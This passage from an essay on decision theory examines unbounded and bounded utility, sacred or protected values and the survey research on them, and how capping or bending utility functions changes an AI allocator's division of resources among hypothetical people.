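Every bet has a positive expected value, and the values add up to 1/2. But if Ben takes them all, he loses exactly 1 unit no matter which toss first lands heads. He loses 1 if it is the first toss, loses 4 and wins 3 if it is the second, and loses 10 and wins 9 if it is the third. A reader commenting on *Trust in Bayes* traces the problem to the mathematics of infinite sums. When utilities are unbounded, the expected value of infinitely many bets taken together can differ from the sum of their expected values.

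This loss happens only if Ben takes infinitely many bets. Wherever he stops, one more bet looks like an improvement, so he has no best place to stop. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave what seems a fair answer to McGee by arguing that a person in that position isn't irrational for choosing a plan that some other plan beats.

Russell and Isaacs give a case that this answer doesn't cover, because it involves only a few choices. Lin values money as Ben values units, and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for another St Petersburg ticket and add $100. The ride there and back costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's coin first came up heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved and worth more to her than the $116 she would get by swapping, so she goes home with it,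 $50 poorer. She would have refused to swap after any number of tosses, so she could have foreseen this and stayed at home. In a variant where she does look ahead, she pays $50 to avoid hearing how her own ticket turned out.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This principle says that if a person would consider B at least as good as A whatever the answer to some question is, they should consider B at least as good as A before they know the answer, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The version for questions with finitely many answers is a standard part of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite version, such as that a person shouldn't pay to avoid information, support the infinite version about equally well.

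Russell and Isaacs's principle rules out Ben's preferences, but not necessarily Chloe's. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy it if and only if a list of bounded numbers, compared in order of importance, can represent them. Chloe's list could put the shrine first and her comfort second, as long as her comfort has a limit. A hierarchy of values can continue downwards forever, but it must have a highest level. So a proof that utility must be bounded would not, by itself, show that Chloe's preferences can be put on a 0–1 scale.

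### Two people with unbounded welfare

A planner who adds up unbounded utilities faces a further difficulty. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) compares two gambles for Ann and Bob. In the first, both get the same St Petersburg prize. In the second, a fair coin decides which of them gets 2 and which gets a larger prize.

| Chance | First gamble: each gets | Total | Second gamble: they get | Total |
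|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 8 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 16 | 16 and 2 | 18 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

In both gambles, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Neither has any reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so a planner who follows the Pareto principle should be indifferent too. Yet the second gamble's total is higher by 2 in every row, so a planner who always prefers a higher total must prefer it.

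Limits on how good and how bad a life can be would prevent this conflict, but they are not enough when the number of people can vary. In another of Goodsell's cases, a coin determines a number 2^n and God then presses either a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative has arranged for the blue button to create 2^n Saturnians. Jupiter's representative must choose which button will create 2^n equally well-off Jovians. The choice doesn't change anyone's chance of existing, but Goodsell proves from plausible principles that one option must be better than the other. He concludes that a shared ranking cannot depend only on each person's own prospects. He doesn't conclude that welfare must be bounded, so a defender of total utilitarianism can keep unbounded value by rejecting this form of the Pareto principle. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities relies on a closely related principle.

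### Reckless, timid or intransitive

All of these arguments involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, begin with a finite series of trades. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further offer multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

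Anyone faced with these offers has to accept one of three things.

- *Recklessness:* for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- *Timidity:* at some point, no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Intransitivity:* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

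A person who maximizes expected utility is reckless exactly when their utility has no upper limit, and timid otherwise. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough to avoid recklessness, because a person with logarithmic utility is risk-averse but has no upper limit on utility. A person with intransitive preferences has no utility function, so there is nothing to normalize.

Recklessness has an obvious drawback. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes the economist Robert Aumann's argument that if utility were unbounded, then no matter how small the chance of winning, some prize would be worth staking a long and happy life on. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people also face problems like the St Petersburg paradox, even if they don't maximize expected utility. Under weak assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any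 finite reward for certain.

Timidity has drawbacks too. With ten units, Ana is so close to her limit that she would refuse a 1-in-20,000 risk of losing them even for a billion units. Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example, in which 10^10 extra happy years take someone almost to the limit. One coin toss offers 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person may choose the first, because the extra second of misery counts for more than the additional happy years.

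A timid person can reject the result of a series of obvious improvements. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. The first modification makes the machine save 10,000, except that in 1% of cases it malfunctions and saves 999. Each further modification multiplies the number normally saved by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 modifications, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and a malfunction saves nobody. Some timid views imply that the resulting raffle is no better than the original.

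Distant events also matter to a timid planner who cares about the total amount of good in the world. If things have gone well enough in remote galaxies, the world is already near the limit, and helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. Timid views favour long shots too, though different ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. The planner may give up a modest benefit for everyone alive in order to help a few people in the unlikely event that the conspiracy was real, because only then would the world be far enough from the limit for help to make much difference.

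This objection is weaker against a limit on Ana's own utility. She wants a modest flat, and what happens in other galaxies doesn't affect how close she is to having one. A limit seems natural for wants like hers, but much less natural for the value of saving more lives or preventing more suffering.

### Defences of unbounded utility

Each impossibility proof uses a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, and one reply is to exclude such gambles. If the table in the proof stops after a finite number of rows, replacing the last prize introduces a larger prize that wasn't in the original gamble. Ben then prefers a different gamble to the original, which is not a contradiction. His preferences over finite gambles satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

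Another option is to allow infinite gambles as long as large prizes are unlikely enough. If the chance of 2^n units is 3/4^n instead of 1/2^n, the chances still add up to 1, and the gamble is worth only 3 units to Ben. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends Savage's theory to unbounded utility and allows any distribution with a finite mean, such as the bell curve. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that are implied by Savage's but permit unbounded utility.

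But Ben must be certain he will never face a gamble of the excluded kind. If he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that his future contains a St Petersburg gamble, his expected utility is infinite, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. The AI has only 1,000 units to divide, which protects Ben in that decision. Someone whose utility depends on the whole future of the universe has no such protection unless they are certain that physics limits what can happen. Giving simple hypotheses more probability than complicated ones doesn't help either, because a few symbols can describe an enormous prize.

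Some philosophers would change the decision rule instead. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, relies on stochastic dominance, which favours an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. He argues that, for a person who is sufficiently uncertain about the rest of the world, this rule agrees with expected utility in most ordinary cases but avoids most of its paradoxes. Bradley Monton would ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas object that any outcome, described in enough detail, is improbable enough to ignore. A version that discounts only extreme outcomes avoids this problem, but near its threshold a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in the prize. Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) rejects the demand for a rule that works everywhere, arguing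 that decision theory breaks down when values are huge and that people may then reasonably do without it.

Others defend Ben's values directly. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024), Calvin Baker argues that it seems rational to value each further happy day as much as the last and to be neutral about risk in pursuing happy days. Anyone who does both has an unbounded utility function. Baker also endorses Monton's argument that one can always imagine more orphans to help, and that the wellbeing of those added matters "just as much" as that of the others. Baker claims to have given a reason to doubt that rational people must have bounded utility, but not to have settled the dispute.

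McGee himself was uneasy about bounded utility. He pointed out that if a chocolate bar always adds the same amount to a person's bounded utility, they would give up a thousand years of complete happiness, starting at some future date, for a chocolate bar today. Russell and Isaacs find that preference strange. They see nothing wrong with Methuselah, who would pay a dollar for any nonzero chance of extending his life, provided the extension is long enough. After defending their principle for most of the paper, they admit that they are not sure what to think.

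The case for incoherence is strongest against someone who wants a single rule for every conceivable gamble, including infinite ones. It is much weaker against Ben's preference for 1,001 units over 1,000, or his risk neutrality over amounts an AI could give him. An AI that capped his utility within those amounts would override preferences that none of the proofs shows to be incoherent.

### A bound without a number

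Even if Ben accepts that his utility must have a limit, the proofs do not determine where it is. They rule out an endless sequence of outcomes that keeps doubling in value, but they allow a sequence with ten steps or ten billion.

This matters because the limit determines Ben's weight if his scale covers every conceivable amount. Suppose his utility for b units is B · (1 − e^(−b/B)), the same nearly straight curve as before but with a limit of B. Then his range is B, so his weight is 1/B.

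| Ben's limit B | Chance of 1,000 units he finds as good as 500 for certain | Weight | Score for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50.01% | 1/10^6 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 50.00001% | 1/10^9 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 50.00000001% | 1/10^12 | 0.000000001 |

All three versions of Ben are coherent, and no realistic test of his choices between ordinary gambles could tell them apart. But if his limit is a million, the AI would take all 1,000 units from him only if that spared Ana a risk of at least about one in a thousand of losing everything. If his limit is a trillion, a risk of one in a billion is enough.

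If the AI instead scales Ben's utility over the 1,000 units it can distribute, his weight is about 1/1,000 in all three cases, as it was when he had no limit.

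## What studies show about unlimited wants and sacred values

The more people resemble Ben or Chloe, the more these problems matter in practice. Psychologists have surveyed people about unlimited wants and, in separate research, about values they refuse to trade.

### How much money people want

The most direct evidence on unlimited wants comes from the psychologist Paul Bain and his colleagues, who asked roughly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they wanted in it. The researchers presented the choice as a lottery because people might ask for less if they pictured the long hours or the crimes it could take to get rich, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion in multiples of ten, all with the same odds. The top prize would have made the winner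 the richest person in the world at the time.

Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% of people chose the $100 billion. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain puts the overall share below 25%. In most countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. Younger people chose the top prize more often than older people, while gender, education and social class made little difference. The top prize was also more popular in countries that accept inequality more readily and put more emphasis on group life. Almost 40% chose it in Indonesia, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK.

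These figures probably overstate how many people resemble Ben, because Ana, whose utility keeps rising towards its limit, would also have chosen the top prize. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer people gambles and see whether the lowest chance of winning they would accept keeps falling as the prize grows. Bain's survey is more informative about the people who chose a smaller prize, who seem to have a best outcome as far as money for their own lives goes.

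Some economists objected that earlier research had already shown wants to be insatiable. Richard Easterlin had used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, they owned and which they wanted. He concluded that people go on wanting about two more goods than they have, however much they earn. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer. Someone who owns all ten goods may still want other things, but the survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, and only about half said yes.

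Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well-being and income*, found no income above which well-being stops rising with income. Across several datasets, well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income, which has no upper limit. However, the data cover only incomes people actually have, and a curve with a distant limit could look the same over that range. Well-being also differs from what people want, since someone may want money for a purpose that will never make them happier.

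Asking people how much money they want for themselves can't show whether there is a limit to how many lives they want saved. A person might need only $10 million for her own ideal life and still think that saving the millionth stranger matters as much as saving the first. Bain found that people who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. The survey also didn't include a question about how long the ideal life should last. Ten million dollars may buy all the comfort someone wants for eighty years, but she might want each further year as much as the last. The philosophical case for unbounded utility rests mainly on extra lives and extra happy days, so a limit on how much money people want does little to weaken it.

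### Asking whether a value has a price

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one to which a community attaches "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members reject any comparison with ordinary goods. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) calls much the same thing a protected value. In the usual test, people read about an action, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and say whether it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough or unacceptable no matter how great they are. Anyone who gives the second answer has a protected value.

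Baron and Spranca argue that such values come from rules about what a person may do, not only from how bad the results are. People who want to protect forests, for example, say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change nothing. Chloe, by contrast, cares whether the shrine survives, not who destroys it. A shared objective that ranks outcomes can include her concern, but it can include a rule about actions only if each outcome specifies who did what.

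People with protected values also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated this indifference to quantity with one method of eliciting preferences, but found that the result depends on the method.

Other researchers ask for a price directly. *Alcohol and morality* uses a 20-item scale on which people say how much money they would need to do things such as sticking a pin into a child's palm or cursing their parents to their face. They can answer that they would do it for free, for an amount up to $1 million, or not for any amount. Someone who would do it for $50 million has no accurate answer, and may well choose the last one.

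### Counterexamples and tiny risks

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments, most of them online and each with about 50 people, to test whether people who call an action unacceptable no matter how great its benefits hold to that judgment. In the first, 50 students judged 13 actions and, on average, ruled out 57% of them in this way. The share of students who ruled out an action ranged from 28% for eating tuna whose capture kills dolphins to 90% for a factory dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out. They thought of one about half the time, but changed only about 10% of their judgments.

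A later experiment asked participants to reconsider some of their refusals in this way but not others. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% among the refusals they reconsidered and stayed about the same among the rest. Of 51 reconsidered refusals, 17 changed after participants thought of a counterexample, while in 16 cases they thought of one but still repeated the absolute answer. In the other 18 cases, they could think of no acceptable trade.

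In another experiment, which introduced risk, 49 people imagined advising the US government on a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper farming in America to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. For each pairing of benefit and harm, participants first said whether they would approve the wheat at various levels of risk. They could then say that it was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or unacceptable even with no harm. Baron and Leshner counted both answers as protected values. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

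| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

In 43% of the cases with a protected value, people approved a one-in-ten-million risk and moments later said they would accept no harm, or would not accept the wheat at all. Some of these answers can't reflect a sacred value, since people gave them in 11% of cases even when the only harm was the stomach ache. In the other 57% of cases with a protected value, people did not approve even the smallest risk on the list.

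Those who approved may have treated one in ten million as zero. To check, Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125, as well as its probability. Someone who really would never trade a value away should care only whether the harm occurs, but the amount mattered about as much for protected values as for others. People with protected values also accepted 36% of the risks when they rated the risks first, but only 18% when they stated their values first. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

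Some of these answers can be read as consistent. Suppose losing the shrine would lower Chloe's utility by 1,000 units, and no amount of comfort could ever raise it by more than 1. She would truthfully say that no comfort could make up for the certain loss of the shrine. But she would accept a risk of losing it of less than about one in a thousand in exchange for the greatest possible comfort. Baron and Leshner mention in passing that willingness to trade at low risk should carry over to high risk unless the utility of the benefit has a maximum, as it does here. The standard question therefore can't identify a lexical value even when everyone answers it honestly and consistently.

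### Taboo trade-offs and offers of money

People often find it offensive even to compare sacred values with money. Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups about ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and about buying and selling things like votes, organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. Libertarians reported little outrage at either.

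In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or use the money for equipment and salaries. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and spent the money on the hospital. It was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he saved him after long thought. In another version, the director had one liver for two dying boys and had to choose between them, and people thought better of him when he took his time. Baron and Leshner likewise found that when two protected values conflicted, participants usually saw nothing immoral in giving up one for the other.

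The wording of a choice can change the answer. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that describing outcomes as gains or losses made no difference to people with strong protected values but strongly affected people with few.

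Most of this research used American students and imaginary situations, and some psychologists concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with far more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they also ruled out any trade, however much it would benefit their people. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists who refused to give up any of the Land of Israel. Among the Palestinians, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees were absolutists.

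Each participant then judged one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the settlers' basic version, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Students and refugees judged similar deals involving their own sacred values.

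A material benefit such as money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. A symbolic concession by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. It cut the odds that settlers would express intense support for violence by three quarters, and roughly halved the odds that refugees would report joy at news of a suicide attack. The concession did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so its effect doesn't seem to come from better prospects of peace.

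Neither a high price nor a lexical ranking explains the reaction to money. If Chloe were going to lose the shrine anyway, she would rather receive $1 million than nothing. The absolutists seem to have objected to selling the land as well as to losing it. A utility function can represent this by scoring "lost" and "sold" as different outcomes, but an AI that records only what happened to the land would miss the difference. The evidence is limited, though, because each participant reported anger and expected violence after seeing only one version of the deal, and none chose between the paid and unpaid versions.

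Sacred commitments can also last for years. *What Sustains Wars*, a review, describes a study of inmates in 35 Spanish prisons. Over an average of nearly five years since sentencing, convicted jihadists stayed attached to their religion, while members of violent gangs became less attached to honour, their main value. The study used attachment as a stand-in for sacred values and did not test whether the inmates would trade those values for something else.

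### Absolute limits for AI

Some people hold views of this kind about AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four uses of AI, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded possible risks and benefits.

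Friis and Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025) used 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations by Americans to separate objections that fade as AI improves from objections that persist however well it performs. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, the 2,357 participants accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations with present AI, and for 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a human. People would probably protect fewer than the remaining 42% however large the benefit, because "better and cheaper" is a limited benefit. Someone who rejects a better and cheaper automated priest or judge might accept one that also prevented a war.

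Perceived risk and benefit still help predict which uses of AI people accept, according to *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), which covers 100 uses. The figures for refusal are based on what people say would change their minds, and the wheat experiment shows how far such statements can differ from the same people's choices.

### What a refusal means

A person who refuses every trade may have a lexical value, or a finite value larger than anything offered. They may also be protesting the question or holding out for a better deal. These explanations predict different behaviour.

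| Explanation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A finite but very large value | The person accepts a small enough risk, and demands more as the risk rises |
| A lexical ranking | The person refuses every added risk, and would give up all their comfort to reduce an existing risk slightly |
| A protest at the question | The person won't name a price, but makes the same trade when it comes up as an ordinary choice |
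| A bargaining stance | The person gives way in private, or when their answer can't affect the deal |

Giving up comfort to reduce a risk is probably the most informative of these responses, because it requires a real sacrifice. If Chloe has a lexical value, she should sell her house to cut the chance of a fire at the shrine from two in ten million to one in ten million. Few people live like this. Baron and Leshner point out that people who say life has no price will still cross a street to collect a large cheque. They also warn against inferring too much from such behaviour, because people may fall short of values they sincerely hold.

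Protest is common enough in environmental surveys that researchers often replace "how much?" with a yes-or-no question about a particular sum. Baron and Leshner cite an experiment by Baron and Spranca as evidence that protected values are more than a bargaining posture. But the participants in that experiment had nothing to gain from exaggerating, as people would if their answers determined their weight in a shared objective.

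Suppose someone tries to measure Chloe's values with a standard gamble, which asks what chance of the worst outcome she would accept. Her house is cold and the shrine is safe. She can have a warm house, but only by accepting a chance p that she ends up with neither the warmth nor the shrine. Call the gain from warmth 1 and the cost of losing the shrine L. At the highest risk she accepts, the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

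(1 − p) · 1 = p · L, so L = (1 − p)/p

If the highest risk she accepts is one in ten, L is 9. At one in a thousand, L is 999, and at one in ten million, it is almost ten million. If she accepts no risk at all, the formula divides by zero. A questionnaire can't establish that she would refuse every risk, because its list of risks has to stop somewhere. If the lowest risk listed is one in ten million and she refuses it, her answer shows only that L is more than about ten million.

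Entering infinity for L makes the survey useless. Baron and Leshner note that if one person puts an infinite value on a forest, the average value is infinite whatever values everyone else gives. If two people put infinite values on conflicting things, the survey can't be used to decide between them. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that the idea of infinite utility is coherent.

Putting Chloe on a 0–1 scale avoids the infinity but loses most of her other preferences. If the warm house with the shrine intact scores 1 and the loss of both scores 0, the standard gamble gives the cold house with the shrine intact a score of 1 − p, where p is the largest risk of losing both that she would accept for the warm house. If she refuses every risk, p is 0 and the cold house scores 1, the same as the warm house she prefers. If she accepts a risk of one in ten million, heating her house adds a ten-millionth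 to the shared objective, while giving Ben one more of the AI's 1,000 units adds a thousandth. The AI would give Ben the unit even if the same unit could heat 9,000 houses for people like Chloe.

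## Capping a utility function or bending it below a ceiling

Range normalization fails for Ben because his utility has no highest value to set as the top of the scale. Two repairs provide a top by changing his utility function. A cap treats everything above a chosen level as equal to that level. A bounded transformation passes his utility through a curve that keeps rising but flattens towards a ceiling. Neither repair helps Chloe as long as she puts the shrine first in every gamble, because she then has no utility function to cap or transform.

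### A cap at 50 units

A cap at M replaces Ben's utility u with min(u, M), the smaller of the two numbers. If utility has no lower limit either, a floor at m does the same job at the bottom, and the full formula is max(m, min(u, M)). Ben can't have fewer than zero units, so his floor is 0 and his score for b units is

min(b, M) / M

Ben's weight, the amount each unit adds to the shared objective, is 1/M up to the cap and zero above it.

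Suppose the AI caps Ben's score at the level he reaches with 50 of its 1,000 units. Ana gets the first 3.9 units, because until then each adds more than 1/50 to her score. Ben gets the next 50. Further units would add nothing to his score but a tiny amount to Ana's, so she gets the rest and ends up with 950. Without the cap, she had 6.9 units and Ben had 993. The cap therefore moves about 943 units from Ben to Ana and raises her utility by about 0.001.

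| Cap | Ben's weight below the cap | Ben gets | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/50 | 50 | 950 |
| 500 | 1/500 | 500 | 500 |
| 990 | 1/990 | 990 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 993.1 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 986.2 | 13.8 |

Ben's share equals the cap for caps up to about 993. Above that, the cap no longer limits his share, and raising it only lowers his weight. A low cap can get him more when resources are scarce. If the AI had only 30 units, Ben would get 26 with a cap of 50 and 23 with a cap of 1,000.

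The cap also makes the AI indifferent to some things that matter to Ben and take nothing from anyone else. Suppose 450 units are of no use to anyone but him, and the AI can either add them to his 50 or let them go to waste. He scores 1 with either 50 or 500 units, so the AI has no reason to save them. This violates the strong Pareto principle even though no gamble is involved. The AI could break ties in Ben's favour, but the slightest benefit to Ana would still outweigh all 450 units.

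### Three curves

A curve avoids this indifference because more always counts for something. Three common ones, for a utility of x, are

- the ratio curve, x/(x + k)
- the exponential curve, 1 − e^(−x/k)
- the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x/k)).

All three have a ceiling of 1. The first two equal 0 when x is 0. The logistic curve also covers negative utilities, so it has a floor as well, and it maps a utility of 0 to one half.

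The parameter k sets how quickly the curve flattens. On the ratio curve, it is the utility at which a person is halfway to the ceiling. Ben's weight is now the slope of the curve, which changes with the amount he already has:

weight at x = k/(x + k)²

With k = 100, his weight is 1/100 when he has nothing and 1/10,000 when he has 900 units, a hundredth of what it was at the start. To divide the 1,000 units, the AI again gives Ana units until her next one adds as little as Ben's:

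e^(−a) = 100/(1100 − a)², so a ≈ 9.4

The other two curves flatten faster.

| Curve, with k = 100 | Score for 100 units | Weight at 0 | Weight at 900 | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.50 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 9.4 |
| Exponential | 0.63 | 1/100 | about 1/810,000 | 14.5 |
| Logistic | 0.73 | 1/400 | about 1/810,000 | 14.5 |

Ben keeps more than 98% of the units on every curve, while the cap at 50 left him with 5%. Changing k makes little difference to the division either. On the ratio curve, Ana gets 13.8 units when k is 1, 8.3 when it is 1,000 and 9.4 again when it is 10,000. Her amount falls and then rises because a larger k lowers Ben's weight at the start but slows its decline. At any given x, his weight is greatest when k equals x.

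The curve matters more when Ana's and Ben's interests conflict. If a flood had a 70% chance of destroying everything Ana received, an AI that scored Ben on a straight line from 0 to 1,000 would take up to 700 units from him to prevent it. With the ratio curve and k = 100, it would take up to about 960, because his last few hundred units add very little to his score.

A curve can also bend without having a ceiling. The logarithm is the usual example, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses it to argue that rapid growth could reduce conflict over resources. Suppose two rivals each hold half of all resources, and the total then grows a thousandfold. Keeping half raises the natural logarithm of a rival's holdings by 6.9, and seizing 90% instead would add only another 0.6. The essay concedes that real people probably care even less about the extra share than the logarithm implies. But a logarithm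 rises without limit, so it doesn't give Ben a best outcome.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) makes a similar point about AI systems that weigh total wellbeing against other objectives. If the weighting on the total has no upper limit, a large enough population with lives barely worth living outranks a smaller population of very happy people, no matter how much the weighting bends. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. A ceiling can prevent it only if the AI also weighs something other than the total, because bending doesn't change which of two totals is larger.

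### A proposed AI objective with a ceiling

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a bounded curve into an objective for AI systems. Their AI doesn't try to learn what people want. It estimates each person's power, meaning how many different goals the person could attain and how reliably. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of n goals has log₂ n bits of power, so a free choice between two goals is worth 1 bit, and having only one attainable goal is worth 0. The AI then adds up

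−2^(−ξI)

over everybody, where I is a person's power in bits and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive parameter. This expression rises towards a ceiling of 0, so a person's weight falls to zero as their power becomes infinite.

Heitzig and Potham derive the curve from axioms. One requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged, and another that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increase it. The axioms leave the parameter ξ free. Taking away someone's last bit lowers the total by 1 − 2^(−ξ), while a person who already has 1 bit can never add more than 2^(−ξ), however powerful they become. So even if 2^ξ − 1 such people gain power, their gains cannot make up for the loss. That is one person if ξ is 1, seven if it is 3 and 1,023 if it is 10. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, but suggest that the idea of minimal individual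 rights could justify it.

This objective avoids the problem of "utility monsters", people who gain so much from resources that maximizing the sum of utilities would give them everything. But it does so by ignoring what people want. If Ana and Ben gained power from units in the same way, the AI would normally give them 500 each, although Ana has almost no use for more than ten.

### More than a change of scale

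*Measure of Morality* (2025) restates the rule that changing a utility function preserves the ranking of gambles only if the change is to its zero or unit. Bending Ben's utility function below a ceiling keeps his ranking of guaranteed outcomes but changes his ranking of gambles, while capping it changes both.

Ben finds 500 units for certain exactly as good as a 50% chance of 1,000. On the ratio curve with k = 100, the 500 units score 0.83 and the gamble scores 0.45, the same as 83 units for certain. The AI would give up the 500 units on his behalf only for a 92% chance of 1,000. With a cap of 50, it would treat the gamble as equal to 25 units for certain.

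Both repairs also bring back a problem that range normalization had solved. If a clerk rewrites Ben's utilities in units ten times smaller and k stays at 100, Ben's score for an outcome originally worth 100 units rises from 0.50 to 0.91. Someone must therefore decide what 100 means on each person's scale before applying a common curve, which is the kind of comparison between people that the 0–1 scale was supposed to settle. Eckersley observes that every method for combining objectives contains an exchange rate, which here is in k.

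### Overriding a unanimous preference

Suppose Ben has a business partner, Dora, who also values every unit as much as the last. The AI can give each of them 100 units for certain, or it can toss a coin once and give each of them 300 units on heads and nothing on tails. The coin toss gives each of them 150 units on average, so both prefer it, and nobody else is affected.

With the ratio curve and k = 100, the scores per person are

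sure option: 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5

coin toss: ½ · 300/(300 + 100) = 0.375

The AI gives them the sure 100 units, against the wishes of both. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, one of the conditions from which Harsanyi derived the sum of utilities. Any cap below 200 units has the same result. With a cap of 150, for example, the sure option scores 0.67 and the coin toss 0.5.

Changing the curve only moves the problem to other gambles. A short argument in Gustafsson's *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2021) applies to every curve that flattens as it rises. From any starting point on such a curve, a loss lowers the value by more than an equal gain, or even a very slightly larger one, raises it. At 100 units on the ratio curve, losing 10 lowers the value by 0.0263, and gaining 11 raises it by 0.0261. The AI would refuse a coin toss between those two changes,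 although Ben and Dora would both accept it.

Gustafsson argues against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. As Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) explain, its defenders usually express it by putting everyone's utility through one increasing, flattening curve and adding the results. An AI that does this is therefore prioritarian, whether or not its designers intended it. That may count in favour of the repair, since many people think the worse off should come first. *Assessing risky social situations* notes that many analysts consider utilitarianism's indifference to inequality a fatal flaw, and that under Harsanyi's theorem anyone who wants to correct it must give up either the Pareto principle or expected utility for society as a whole.

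But concern about inequality doesn't support the AI's decision here, because Ben and Dora end up with equal amounts whichever option the AI chooses and however the coin lands. The AI is protecting each of them from a risk of getting nothing that both would willingly take.

### Bending expectations instead

The AI could calculate each person's expected units before applying the curve. The coin toss would then score 150/250 = 0.6 for each person, compared with 0.5 for the sure option, so Ben and Dora would get their gamble.

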